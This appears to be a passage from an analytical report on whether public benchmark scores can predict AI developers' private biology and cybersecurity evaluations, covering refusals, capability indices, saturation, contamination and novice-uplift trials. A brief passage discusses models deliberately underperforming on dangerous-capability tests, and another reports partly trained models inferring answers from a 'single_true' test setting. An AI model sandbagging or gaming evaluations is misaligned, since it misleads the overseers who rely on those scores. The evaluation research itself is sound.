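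Later versions have not removed the difficulty. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported results for a benchmark called SRE Bench, on which the substitutes, now Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. OpenAI includes a test of almost the same name in its cyber evaluations of Astra, so an outsider might well want to compare the two models on it. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with help and 10.69% if every assisted task counts as a failure. Those percentages correspond to 60 and 28 tasks. Treating the assisted tasks as refusals, one can calculate the other two scores:

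- 28/67 ≈ 42% with the assisted tasks left out;
- (28 + 195)/262 ≈ 85% with the assisted tasks counted as successes.

A range from 11% to 85% is too wide to match Fable 5.1 to anything.

Agent software affects how well a model performs, and it can also affect how often the model refuses. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one benchmark's tasks with one agent program and 16.8% with another. The pattern was reversed for the older Opus 5, which generally refused less often with the first program than with the second.

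The developer can also change the filters after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology. General biology scores from June and late August could therefore differ considerably under the same model name. A VCT score would probably change less, because virology remained restricted.

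Such changes are hard to track from published averages. In June, Artificial Analysis reported the share of tasks on which Fable 5 switched models. For Fable 5.1, it instead reported that substitute models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The two figures do not show that switching fell by half, because one is a share of tasks and the other a share of tokens, and a flagged task may use many tokens or very few.

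### Testers with unfiltered access

Serious evaluators do not have to use the public product. OpenAI switched off its biology classifiers for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and supplied helpful-only versions of the last two. Anthropic gives outside testers versions with refusal training, without it, or both. Scores from these testers avoid most of the problems with Fable, and outsiders with a choice should prefer them to scores from a filtered product.

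Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove a model's learned refusals. GPT-5.5 answered every VCT question with its classifiers off, but it refused so many steps of SecureBio's protein-design task that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. A helpful-only version would have been more informative.

Even helpful-only versions are imperfect substitutes. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That seems right for a question-and-answer test, where refusing 3% of the questions can lower a model's score by at most 3 percentage points. In a long exercise with human experts, a single refusal or weak answer at an important step might lower the result more.

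Removing refusal training may also change other behaviour. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 complained of over-optimistic plans and of dose and yield figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic also saw some of these faults in other versions but thought they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the private exercise would somewhat understate what the final model could do for an expert who got past its safeguards.

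The model can also change while testers with early access are evaluating it. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, an early variant with its classifiers off rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task. SecureBio says the variants it tested had the same underlying checkpoint. Only the early variant's score on that task would have measured ability to evade screening, because the updated variant's score would have reflected its refusals.

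A model could also lower its score by deliberately underperforming, and none of the three refusal rules would correct for that. Developers can look for both refusals and deliberate underperformance by reading the test transcripts. According to a system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unusually unhelpful answers. If developers published such results separately for each version, outsiders could judge whether helpful-only and final-model scores can substitute for each other.

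## Whether a public score predicts a private result

An outsider with comparable public scores for the right versions of both models still has to infer the private result from them. There is good reason to think this is possible, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even on quite different subjects. Public scores should therefore contain some information about a test with unpublished results.

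### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model *m* a capability, *C*_m, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, *α*_b. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

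expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))).

A model whose capability index equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

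Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of benchmark scores. It ignores who made each model, when it came out and how much computing power went into it. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula also works backwards. If a model scores *p* on a benchmark, its estimated capability is

*C* = *D*_b + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*_b.

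A score of 72% on ARC-AGI gives a capability estimate of 145.4 + 0.94/0.21 ≈ 149.9, which the formula for WeirdML converts to an expected score of 59%. To predict a private test score the same way, an outsider needs that test's difficulty and slope, which they can estimate only if several models have published results on it.

### How well the index predicts other tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then compared the scores implied by the formula with the real ones using R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These are good results, but the formula had been fitted to the same scores it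 was predicting.

In a harder trial from the same paper, closer to the outsider's problem, Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons for software tasks. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85.

Single benchmarks generally did worse. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Two benchmarks had a negative R², which means guessing the average would have been more accurate. An outsider with scores on many public tests is therefore much better placed to predict a private result than one with only a VCT score.

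The figure of 0.85 is probably too optimistic for comparing today's leading models, because it comes from models of very different strength. In the fit, Claude 2.0 had a capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 had 2.65, while the ten best models were within about 0.2 of each other. R² depends on this spread. If *S* is the standard deviation of the predicted values and *σ* is the typical size of a miss,

R² = *S*² / (*S*² + *σ*²).

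An R² of 0.85 implies that the spread of the predicted values (*S*) is about 2.4 times the typical miss (*σ*). If a group of models had a quarter of that spread and misses of the same size, R² would fall to about 0.26. So the index could reliably separate a strong model from a weak one but still be a poor guide to which of two strong models would do better on a private test.

Some of the prediction errors also differ by company. Claude models scored higher than the index implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. If they are right, a line fitted to Claude models' index values and private coding scores would overestimate a Gemini model's coding score.

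### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the Anthropic ECI (AECI), mainly to see whether its models are improving faster than before. The AECI uses internal benchmark results, and Anthropic warns that its values are not directly comparable with those on Epoch's public leaderboard. The two are easy to confuse because both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Anthropic changed the wording of its Claude Mythos Preview card the day after publishing it to distinguish the AECI from the public index.

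An outsider cannot calculate an AECI for another company's model, because the calculation requires Anthropic's internal tests. But the index is useful for checking whether general ability predicts private results, since Anthropic publishes the index and the private results for the same models. The table shows three of these models, with their VCT scores for comparison.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
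|---|---|---|---|
| AECI (95% interval) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |
| VCT, updated software | 55% | 59% | 58% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: attempts that took full control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| OSS-Fuzz: attempts that found any flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz are private cybersecurity tests. In the Firefox test, Anthropic gives the model a collection of crashes in an outdated version of the browser's JavaScript engine and asks it to turn one into a working exploit. The model makes 250 attempts. The OSS-Fuzz test covers about 830 entry points into open-source programs. The model has to find a flaw itself and gets a higher grade the more control it gains over the program.

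The three models' index values are very close, but Mythos 5.1 produced almost twice as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 5. ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives a rough estimate of the scores to expect, although Anthropic's scale differs slightly from Epoch's. With that slope, Mythos 5.1, which is 1.25 index points above Opus 5, should have scored about 59% on the Firefox test, but it scored 98%. Mythos 5 is slightly below Opus 5 on the index and should have scored about 46%, but it scored 88.4%.

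A steeper slope would not solve the problem. Fitting both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the Firefox test would require a slope of about 3, and the formula would then give Mythos 5 a score of about 2%.

Uncertainty in the index could explain some of the gap. Anthropic obtains its intervals by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, so Mythos 5.1 might be several points ahead of Opus 5. But even if it were 11.7 points ahead, the most the intervals allow, a slope of 0.21 would give it a Firefox score of 93%.

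A more likely explanation is that the index averages over skills in which the models differ, so it can't show a weakness in one specific skill. All three are about equally good at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 at least gained control of a processor register, an important step towards an exploit, in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 90.0% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 was much worse at completing the exploit from there.

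Other private results agree better with the index. On CoBench, which tests how well a model diagnoses faults that Anthropic's engineers once had to solve, Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat higher than Mythos 5 and slightly lower than Opus 5. Anthropic suspects that Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5.1 is an artefact of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations. A small difference in the index can therefore accompany either a small or a very large difference in private results.

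Abilities that appear suddenly are even harder to predict. In an earlier version of the Firefox test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, the next model described, produced 181. Before Mythos Preview, an outsider would have had only private scores near zero, which are almost useless for estimating a test's difficulty or slope. Those scores could have come from a test slightly too hard for the next model or from one far too hard for the next five.

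### A perfect score on ExploitBench

A public test of the same narrow skill should predict a private result better than a general index does, and some evidence supports this. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 substantially on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two public tests of turning known flaws into exploits, as it did on the private Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests.

OpenAI has published a closer comparison, between ExploitBench and a private test with the same design. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version, but OpenAI thought the model's exposure to old flaws during training might have inflated the score. In one task, Astra was given the description and fix for a 2023 flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024, exploited that instead and received full marks.

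For its private version, OpenAI used only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Astra's high public score therefore did not come only from memorization, and an outsider would have been right to take it as a sign of unusual skill.

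It is harder to predict how well Astra would do on the new flaws. A score of 100% sets no upper limit on Astra's ability, and possible contamination makes the lower limit uncertain too. The case therefore supports a rough prediction ("very good at this") better than a numerical one. Conditions for prediction are also about as favourable here as they get, because the two tests share a design and a software engine, and few private evaluations have such a similar public counterpart.

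### Virology scores and other biology tests

Biology is a less favourable case. GPT-6 Astra's VCT score was the highest SecureBio had seen, so an outsider might have expected Astra to beat GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's other tests too. OpenAI published the results for both models.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 67.6% | 61.6% |
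| ReproBAIT: share of published performance reproduced | 69% | 83% |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | 0.726 | 0.728 |

The scores on the two question sets leave out refused questions. The last two rows are agent tasks, and their scores come from helpful-only versions.

Astra did better than Sol on one test, worse on another and about the same on two. The VCT record was a weak reason to expect Astra to do better, because its lead over Sol on VCT was probably small. The two models scored almost the same in OpenAI's own runs, so it would have been sensible to predict that they would do about equally well on other tests.

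That prediction works for the pathogen test, which resembles VCT, and for screening evasion. It is off by 6 points on World Class Bio and by 14 on ReproBAIT, in which the model rebuilds biological AI tools from published papers. Chance may account for part of both errors, especially on ReproBAIT, where the comparison covers only six tasks. Even so, the results fit a plausible pattern in which VCT scores predict scores on similar tests but are a poor guide to other kinds of biological work.

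Many of the private evaluations in system cards differ from public benchmarks in what they test. Anthropic's expert exercises and OpenAI's protein-design tests have much less in common with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) than SecureBio's pathogen questions do.

### A model trained for biology

The relation between two tests can also change when a developer trains a model for one field. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training on the life sciences. OpenAI considers the two models comparable outside biology, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench, a private test of real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

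OpenAI also ran six tests of dangerous biological and chemical capability. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of them: the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, biorisk knowledge, protein binding and DNA design. It did worse on the sixth, a set of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. OpenAI had expected weakness there, because it had not trained the model specifically on virology or on creating biological threats.

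An outsider who knew only the virology scores would have ranked GPT-Rosalind-5.5 below GPT-5.5 and been wrong about most of the private tests. ProtocolQA would have been a better guide, but the outsider could not have told in advance which of the two to trust without knowing what OpenAI had trained the model on.

A general index would not have helped much either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but neither is close to laboratory biology.

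GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses sophisticated biology questions, but OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to, so the comparison may somewhat overstate how much more GPT-Rosalind-5.5 knows. But this doesn't help an outsider trying to predict the published private scores, whatever their cause.

### Saturated tests

All these predictions depend on public tests that still separate strong models. On a saturated test, small differences in score correspond to large differences in estimated capability. With ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 51% adds about 0.2 points to a model's estimated index, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds about 3.4. At 100%, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

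To handle scores near 0% or 100%, Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9% and excludes any model without at least four scores between 10% and 90%. An outsider who relies on one benchmark does not have these safeguards.

Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was given. Solving one fewer would have given it a score of 97% and a finite estimate of its ability, but a perfect score puts no upper limit on that estimate. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would presumably both score close to 100% on Cybench, yet they scored 52.4% and 98.0% on the private Firefox test. A perfect Cybench score is therefore compatible with at least that range of Firefox results.

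This partly results from how people design benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and insensitive everywhere else. The essay adds that spreading the questions over many levels widens the range but leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisier. Only a larger test improves both range and precision, and 40 tasks is a small number.

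Developers usually respond to saturation by dropping the test. In September 2026, OpenAI retired its "Capture the Flag" test and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess whether models had reached the High level in cybersecurity. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a public test of whether models can reproduce known flaws, for the same reason. Each retirement ends a series of paired scores. The replacements may not last long either. ExploitBench came out in May 2026, and Astra had a perfect score on it by September.

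Private tests become saturated too. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests, the tacit-knowledge questions and TroubleshootingBench. Astra answered only about half of the TroubleshootingBench questions correctly, but a test can be nearly saturated at that level if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Once scores on a private test level off, they are easy to predict because any strong model will score near the plateau, but we learn very little about the model from the prediction.

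Sometimes a public benchmark could not have predicted a private result because the private test was flawed. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify the one that binds to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%. Picking at random would score 20%, so the low scores probably reflect how the models approached the task as well as what they knew about proteins. OpenAI also found that some partly trained versions had worked out that there was only one right answer from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true".

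### Contaminated tests

Contamination raises a public score without raising the private result that an outsider wants to predict. It distorts the prediction most when it affects only one developer's models, because a relation fitted to equally contaminated models would already account for it.

A model that has memorised the public LAB-Bench questions, rather than learned the underlying skills, should score lower on the questions FutureHouse held back than on the public ones. Only FutureHouse, or someone it trusts with the held-back questions, can compare the two scores.

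Comparing a model's scores on the public and held-back questions is a good way to detect contamination across the whole benchmark, but it works much less well for a single group of questions. Suppose a model scores about 80%. With roughly 1,900 public questions and 500 held back, the difference between its two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. ProtocolQA has 108 public questions. If FutureHouse held back the same share of that group, there would be about 27 held-back questions, and the margin would be about 17 points. A model could then gain 10 points on ProtocolQA from memorised answers, and the comparison would probably not detect it.

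A fresh set of questions can also show how much of a public score comes from memory, provided that it is about as hard as the original. OpenAI's private version of ExploitBench uses flaws that are too recent for Astra to have read about. If they are no harder to exploit than the old ones, any drop from 100% would measure how much of the public score came from memory. But the questions won't stay new, because a model trained in 2027 may well have seen the flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026.

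### Private tests on other companies' models

The most direct way to check a prediction about a rival's model is to run the private test on it. This has happened at least twice. SecureBio published ABC-Bench, a set of three tasks that AI developers had already used in their system cards. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks on eight models, including two with open weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

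In Fragment Design, the model divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join. In Screening Evasion, it has to disguise the pieces to get them past the suppliers' safety checks. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes these tasks as a small part of what making a dangerous virus would require. The table gives scores out of 1 and excludes refused attempts.

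| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused at least half) | refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused at least half) | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused at least half) | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
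| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The scores for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 are measured results for models from other companies on tests that developers had used privately. Outsiders usually lack such results. The same testers evaluated all eight models, using the same software and scoring.

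The scores also suggest that one private test may not predict another. Across the eight models, the correlation between Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot is about −0.15, even though the same organisation designed both and both involve writing code about DNA assembly. The correlation rises to about 0.2 when the three models that refused at least half of Fragment Design are left out. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Fragment Design but lowest of the eight on Liquid Handling Robot.

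This may make the skills look less related than they are. Several models are at or near the maximum on each task, which hides differences between them, and each model had only ten runs. A set of weaker models might well have shown a clear positive correlation. But the outsider is usually interested in strong models, and among these a high score on one task did not reliably go with a high score on the other.

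Screening Evasion, perhaps the most important task for security, has usable scores for only four of the eight models. Liu and colleagues withheld its prompt to reduce the risk of misuse, so ABC-Bench is still not fully public.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It ran its biology and cybersecurity tests on a version of gpt-oss that it had trained to be as dangerous as possible, on its closed model o3, and on open models from other companies, and reported the results in an accompanying paper. The dangerous version did worse than o3, and on most of the biology tests at least one rival open model came close to the dangerous version.

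Both comparisons use a measurement instead of a prediction, which is clearly better where possible. Open models are the easiest to include, because a developer can run them on its own computers without asking anyone. The developer can also run its private test on a closed model through the model's API, but filters may block many of the questions, and the developer has to send its secret questions to a competitor.

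### How few pairs there are

For most private tests, outsiders have results from only a handful of models from one company. Correlations based on so few models can be badly misleading. For example, across the three Claude models in the earlier table, Firefox scores have a correlation of about 0.2 with AECI values and about 0.9 with VCT scores.

It is almost certainly a coincidence that VCT, a test about growing viruses, tracks the results for breaking into browsers much more closely than an index built from dozens of benchmarks does. The VCT scores differ by at most 4 points, which is within the test's margin of error, and Opus 5 has the lowest score on both tests. Under the older software, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on VCT, so even the direction of the relation is unstable.

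Coincidences of this size are common with three models. If scores on two tests were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation across three models would be above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. The table shows how strong a correlation, positive or negative, must be for chance to produce one that strong less than 5% of the time.

| Number of models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
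| 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

Ho and colleagues, working with public data, also had too few models to compare. FrontierMath scores predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.97, higher than that of their own index, but only about ten models had taken both tests. They attributed the higher R² to the small sample. They did not calculate R² for 20 of their 38 benchmarks because fewer than five models had both a benchmark score and a time horizon.

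It is just as hard to rule out a relation with a small sample. With eight models, the correlation of −0.15 in ABC-Bench has a 95% interval from roughly −0.77 to 0.62, which includes a moderately strong positive relation. The usual formulas also understate the uncertainty here because they treat the models as independent. Several models in a company's series may share data and training methods, so ten Claude models provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

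An outsider can choose from dozens of public benchmarks, and with only five models to compare, some benchmarks will match a private test closely by luck. Searching for the best predictor therefore raises the chance of picking a misleading one. The outsider can avoid this by choosing a benchmark before seeing the private results, or by testing the chosen benchmark on models not used to choose it.

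Developers have far more data than they publish. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR information on that model and other Claude models, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If Anthropic published even a tenth of those scores for ten of its models, along with their results on the private tests, outsiders could begin to estimate how well the benchmark scores predict the private results within the Claude series. They would still need private results from another company's models to test whether the relation holds beyond Claude.

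## Whether a score shows that a threshold was crossed

Even if an outsider estimated an undisclosed model's private score exactly, that score alone would not show whether the model had crossed a threshold. A cut-off score applies to one test, but developers make a threshold determination about the whole model by weighing several tests along with other evidence. A model can therefore pass a cut-off without reaching the danger level, or miss one and still be treated as having reached it, and both happened in September 2026.

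### How developers set cut-off scores

Developers often base a cut-off on how human experts scored on the same test, but they choose different points in the range of expert scores. The 36 virologists who took VCT averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. Anthropic uses the average as its cut-off. OpenAI uses the 78th-percentile score, which it rounds to 31% and treats as an estimate of the 80th percentile. A model that scored 27% would count as notable at Anthropic but would not reach OpenAI's cut-off.

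The table shows the cut-offs that each company used for its lower biological danger level, which is High at OpenAI and CB-1 at Anthropic. The last column gives the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Developer and test | Cut-off | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, VCT | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists | Above |
| OpenAI, open-ended ProtocolQA | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | Below |
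| OpenAI, tacit knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answer to each question | Above after refusal adjustment |
| OpenAI, TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | Above |
| Anthropic, VCT | 22.1% | Experts' average | Above |
| Anthropic, long virology tasks | 0.80 on each of two tasks | Fixed score | Above on both |
| Anthropic, DNA screening evasion | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | Fixed requirement | Below (1 of 10) |

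Some of these human baselines come from small groups. A random group of 12 scientists has about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of including nobody from the true top fifth, and a cut-off taken from such a group would be too low. Astra beat the TroubleshootingBench cut-off by 12 points, so a modest error in the cut-off would not have changed that result, but it could change the result for a model that scored closer to it.

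The tacit-knowledge cut-off is stricter than it may look because it is the score of an imaginary person who gives the experts' most common answer to every question. Pooling answers this way cancels some individual mistakes. If three experts each got 70% of questions right and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 78% of the time.

OpenAI had less evidence to work with for its Critical level, which it now assesses with one older test and three new ones. It says that setting cut-offs for the new tests is difficult. It chose provisional ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the cut-offs. An outsider could therefore predict a model's score on one of these tests perfectly and still be wrong about whether the model crossed the threshold, if OpenAI later changed the cut-off.

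### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI tested this only indirectly, with four question sets. It hypothesized that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and tested whether Astra had that knowledge. Astra scored above the cut-off on three of the four sets, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution.

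The three passes are not equally strong evidence. Astra passed the tacit-knowledge test only after the refusal adjustment, and both that test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated. VCT is the only one of the three without either problem.

OpenAI does not say how many of the four tests a model has to pass. ProtocolQA, the one Astra failed, is the only one built from openly published questions, so it is the easiest for an outsider to imitate. An outsider who ran OpenAI's version, got the same 41%, and compared it with the 54% cut-off would have guessed that Astra was below High.

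OpenAI also used red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies with human participants, and it says that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. Its determination is best read as a decision to apply safeguards under uncertainty, not as a finding that Astra would enable a novice to make a weapon.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reasoned similarly about CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks and more than doubled the experts' VCT average, but it met all the DNA screening criteria for only one pathogen. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and gave it the same designation as its predecessors.

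CB-2 is more revealing because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it, even though the model passed a cut-off on two automated tests, the virus-shell test and one on RNA sequences. In the RNA test, a model studies measurements of some sequences, predicts how others will perform and designs new ones. Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's first cut-off, the 75th percentile of their scores, on both prediction and design.

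Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision about models of this class. It gave more weight to ratings from specialists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They rated the model's contribution from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

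The reviewers' comments mattered as well as their ratings. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely has new ideas and tends to return to the same design however people prompt it.
- It accepts the user's framing, makes over-optimistic plans and overlooks how errors build up over a long project.
- It sometimes misstates what published studies found.
- It gives estimates without suitable caution and makes laboratory plans that ignore the stated limits on space or staff.

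A model could have all four weaknesses and still do well on VCT, where it only has to judge statements somebody else wrote.

Some of the human evidence suggested that the model may have crossed the CB-2 threshold. In the crop-disease exercise, graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, which is close to what CB-2 describes. Specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed, but another company could have weighed the same results differently.

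An outsider who knew every automated score for a rival's model would therefore still lack the expert ratings, the reviewers' reasons for them, and the developer's method for combining this evidence into a verdict. Repeating the expert exercise might not establish whether the model crossed the threshold either, because three chemists could disagree by three points on a five-point scale.

Scores do not directly determine safeguards either. The VCT scores of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are too close to tell the models apart, yet Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities more tightly. It did so without applying the CB-2 designation to either model.

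### Two trials with novices

Both companies' lower danger levels concern help for people with little or no specialist training, so it matters whether a model that scores well on biology questions helps such people. Two studies published in February 2026 seem to have opposite results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

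The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless gene therapy virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

That difference is not significant, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

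Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

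Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from VCT, LAB-Bench and four other benchmarks, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

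Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Starting from an accuracy of about 5%, the new odds are

(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 4.16 ≈ 0.22,

which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

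| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No figure |

On VCT, the novices with models outscored the virologists and passed Anthropic's cut-off. They might have scored even higher by copying the models' answers, since models working alone often beat the novices using them.

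Differences between the models cannot explain much of the contrast, because both studies used largely the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance does not explain it well either, because a 3.5-fold gain is above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task.

Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. In the computer study, novices had to answer benchmark questions, and a model able to answer them could do the task for the novice. In the laboratory study, participants still had to keep cells alive, avoid contaminating them and notice when they looked unhealthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique teaches more than reading about it.

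Novices also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models placed their first orders sooner than those who didn't, but were no more likely to order the right items.

Novices with models did no better than those without on the long-form virology task, an exception in the computer study. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper. If so, part of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from helping novices find information, which matters less to someone who already has it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology task, so the result is weak evidence.

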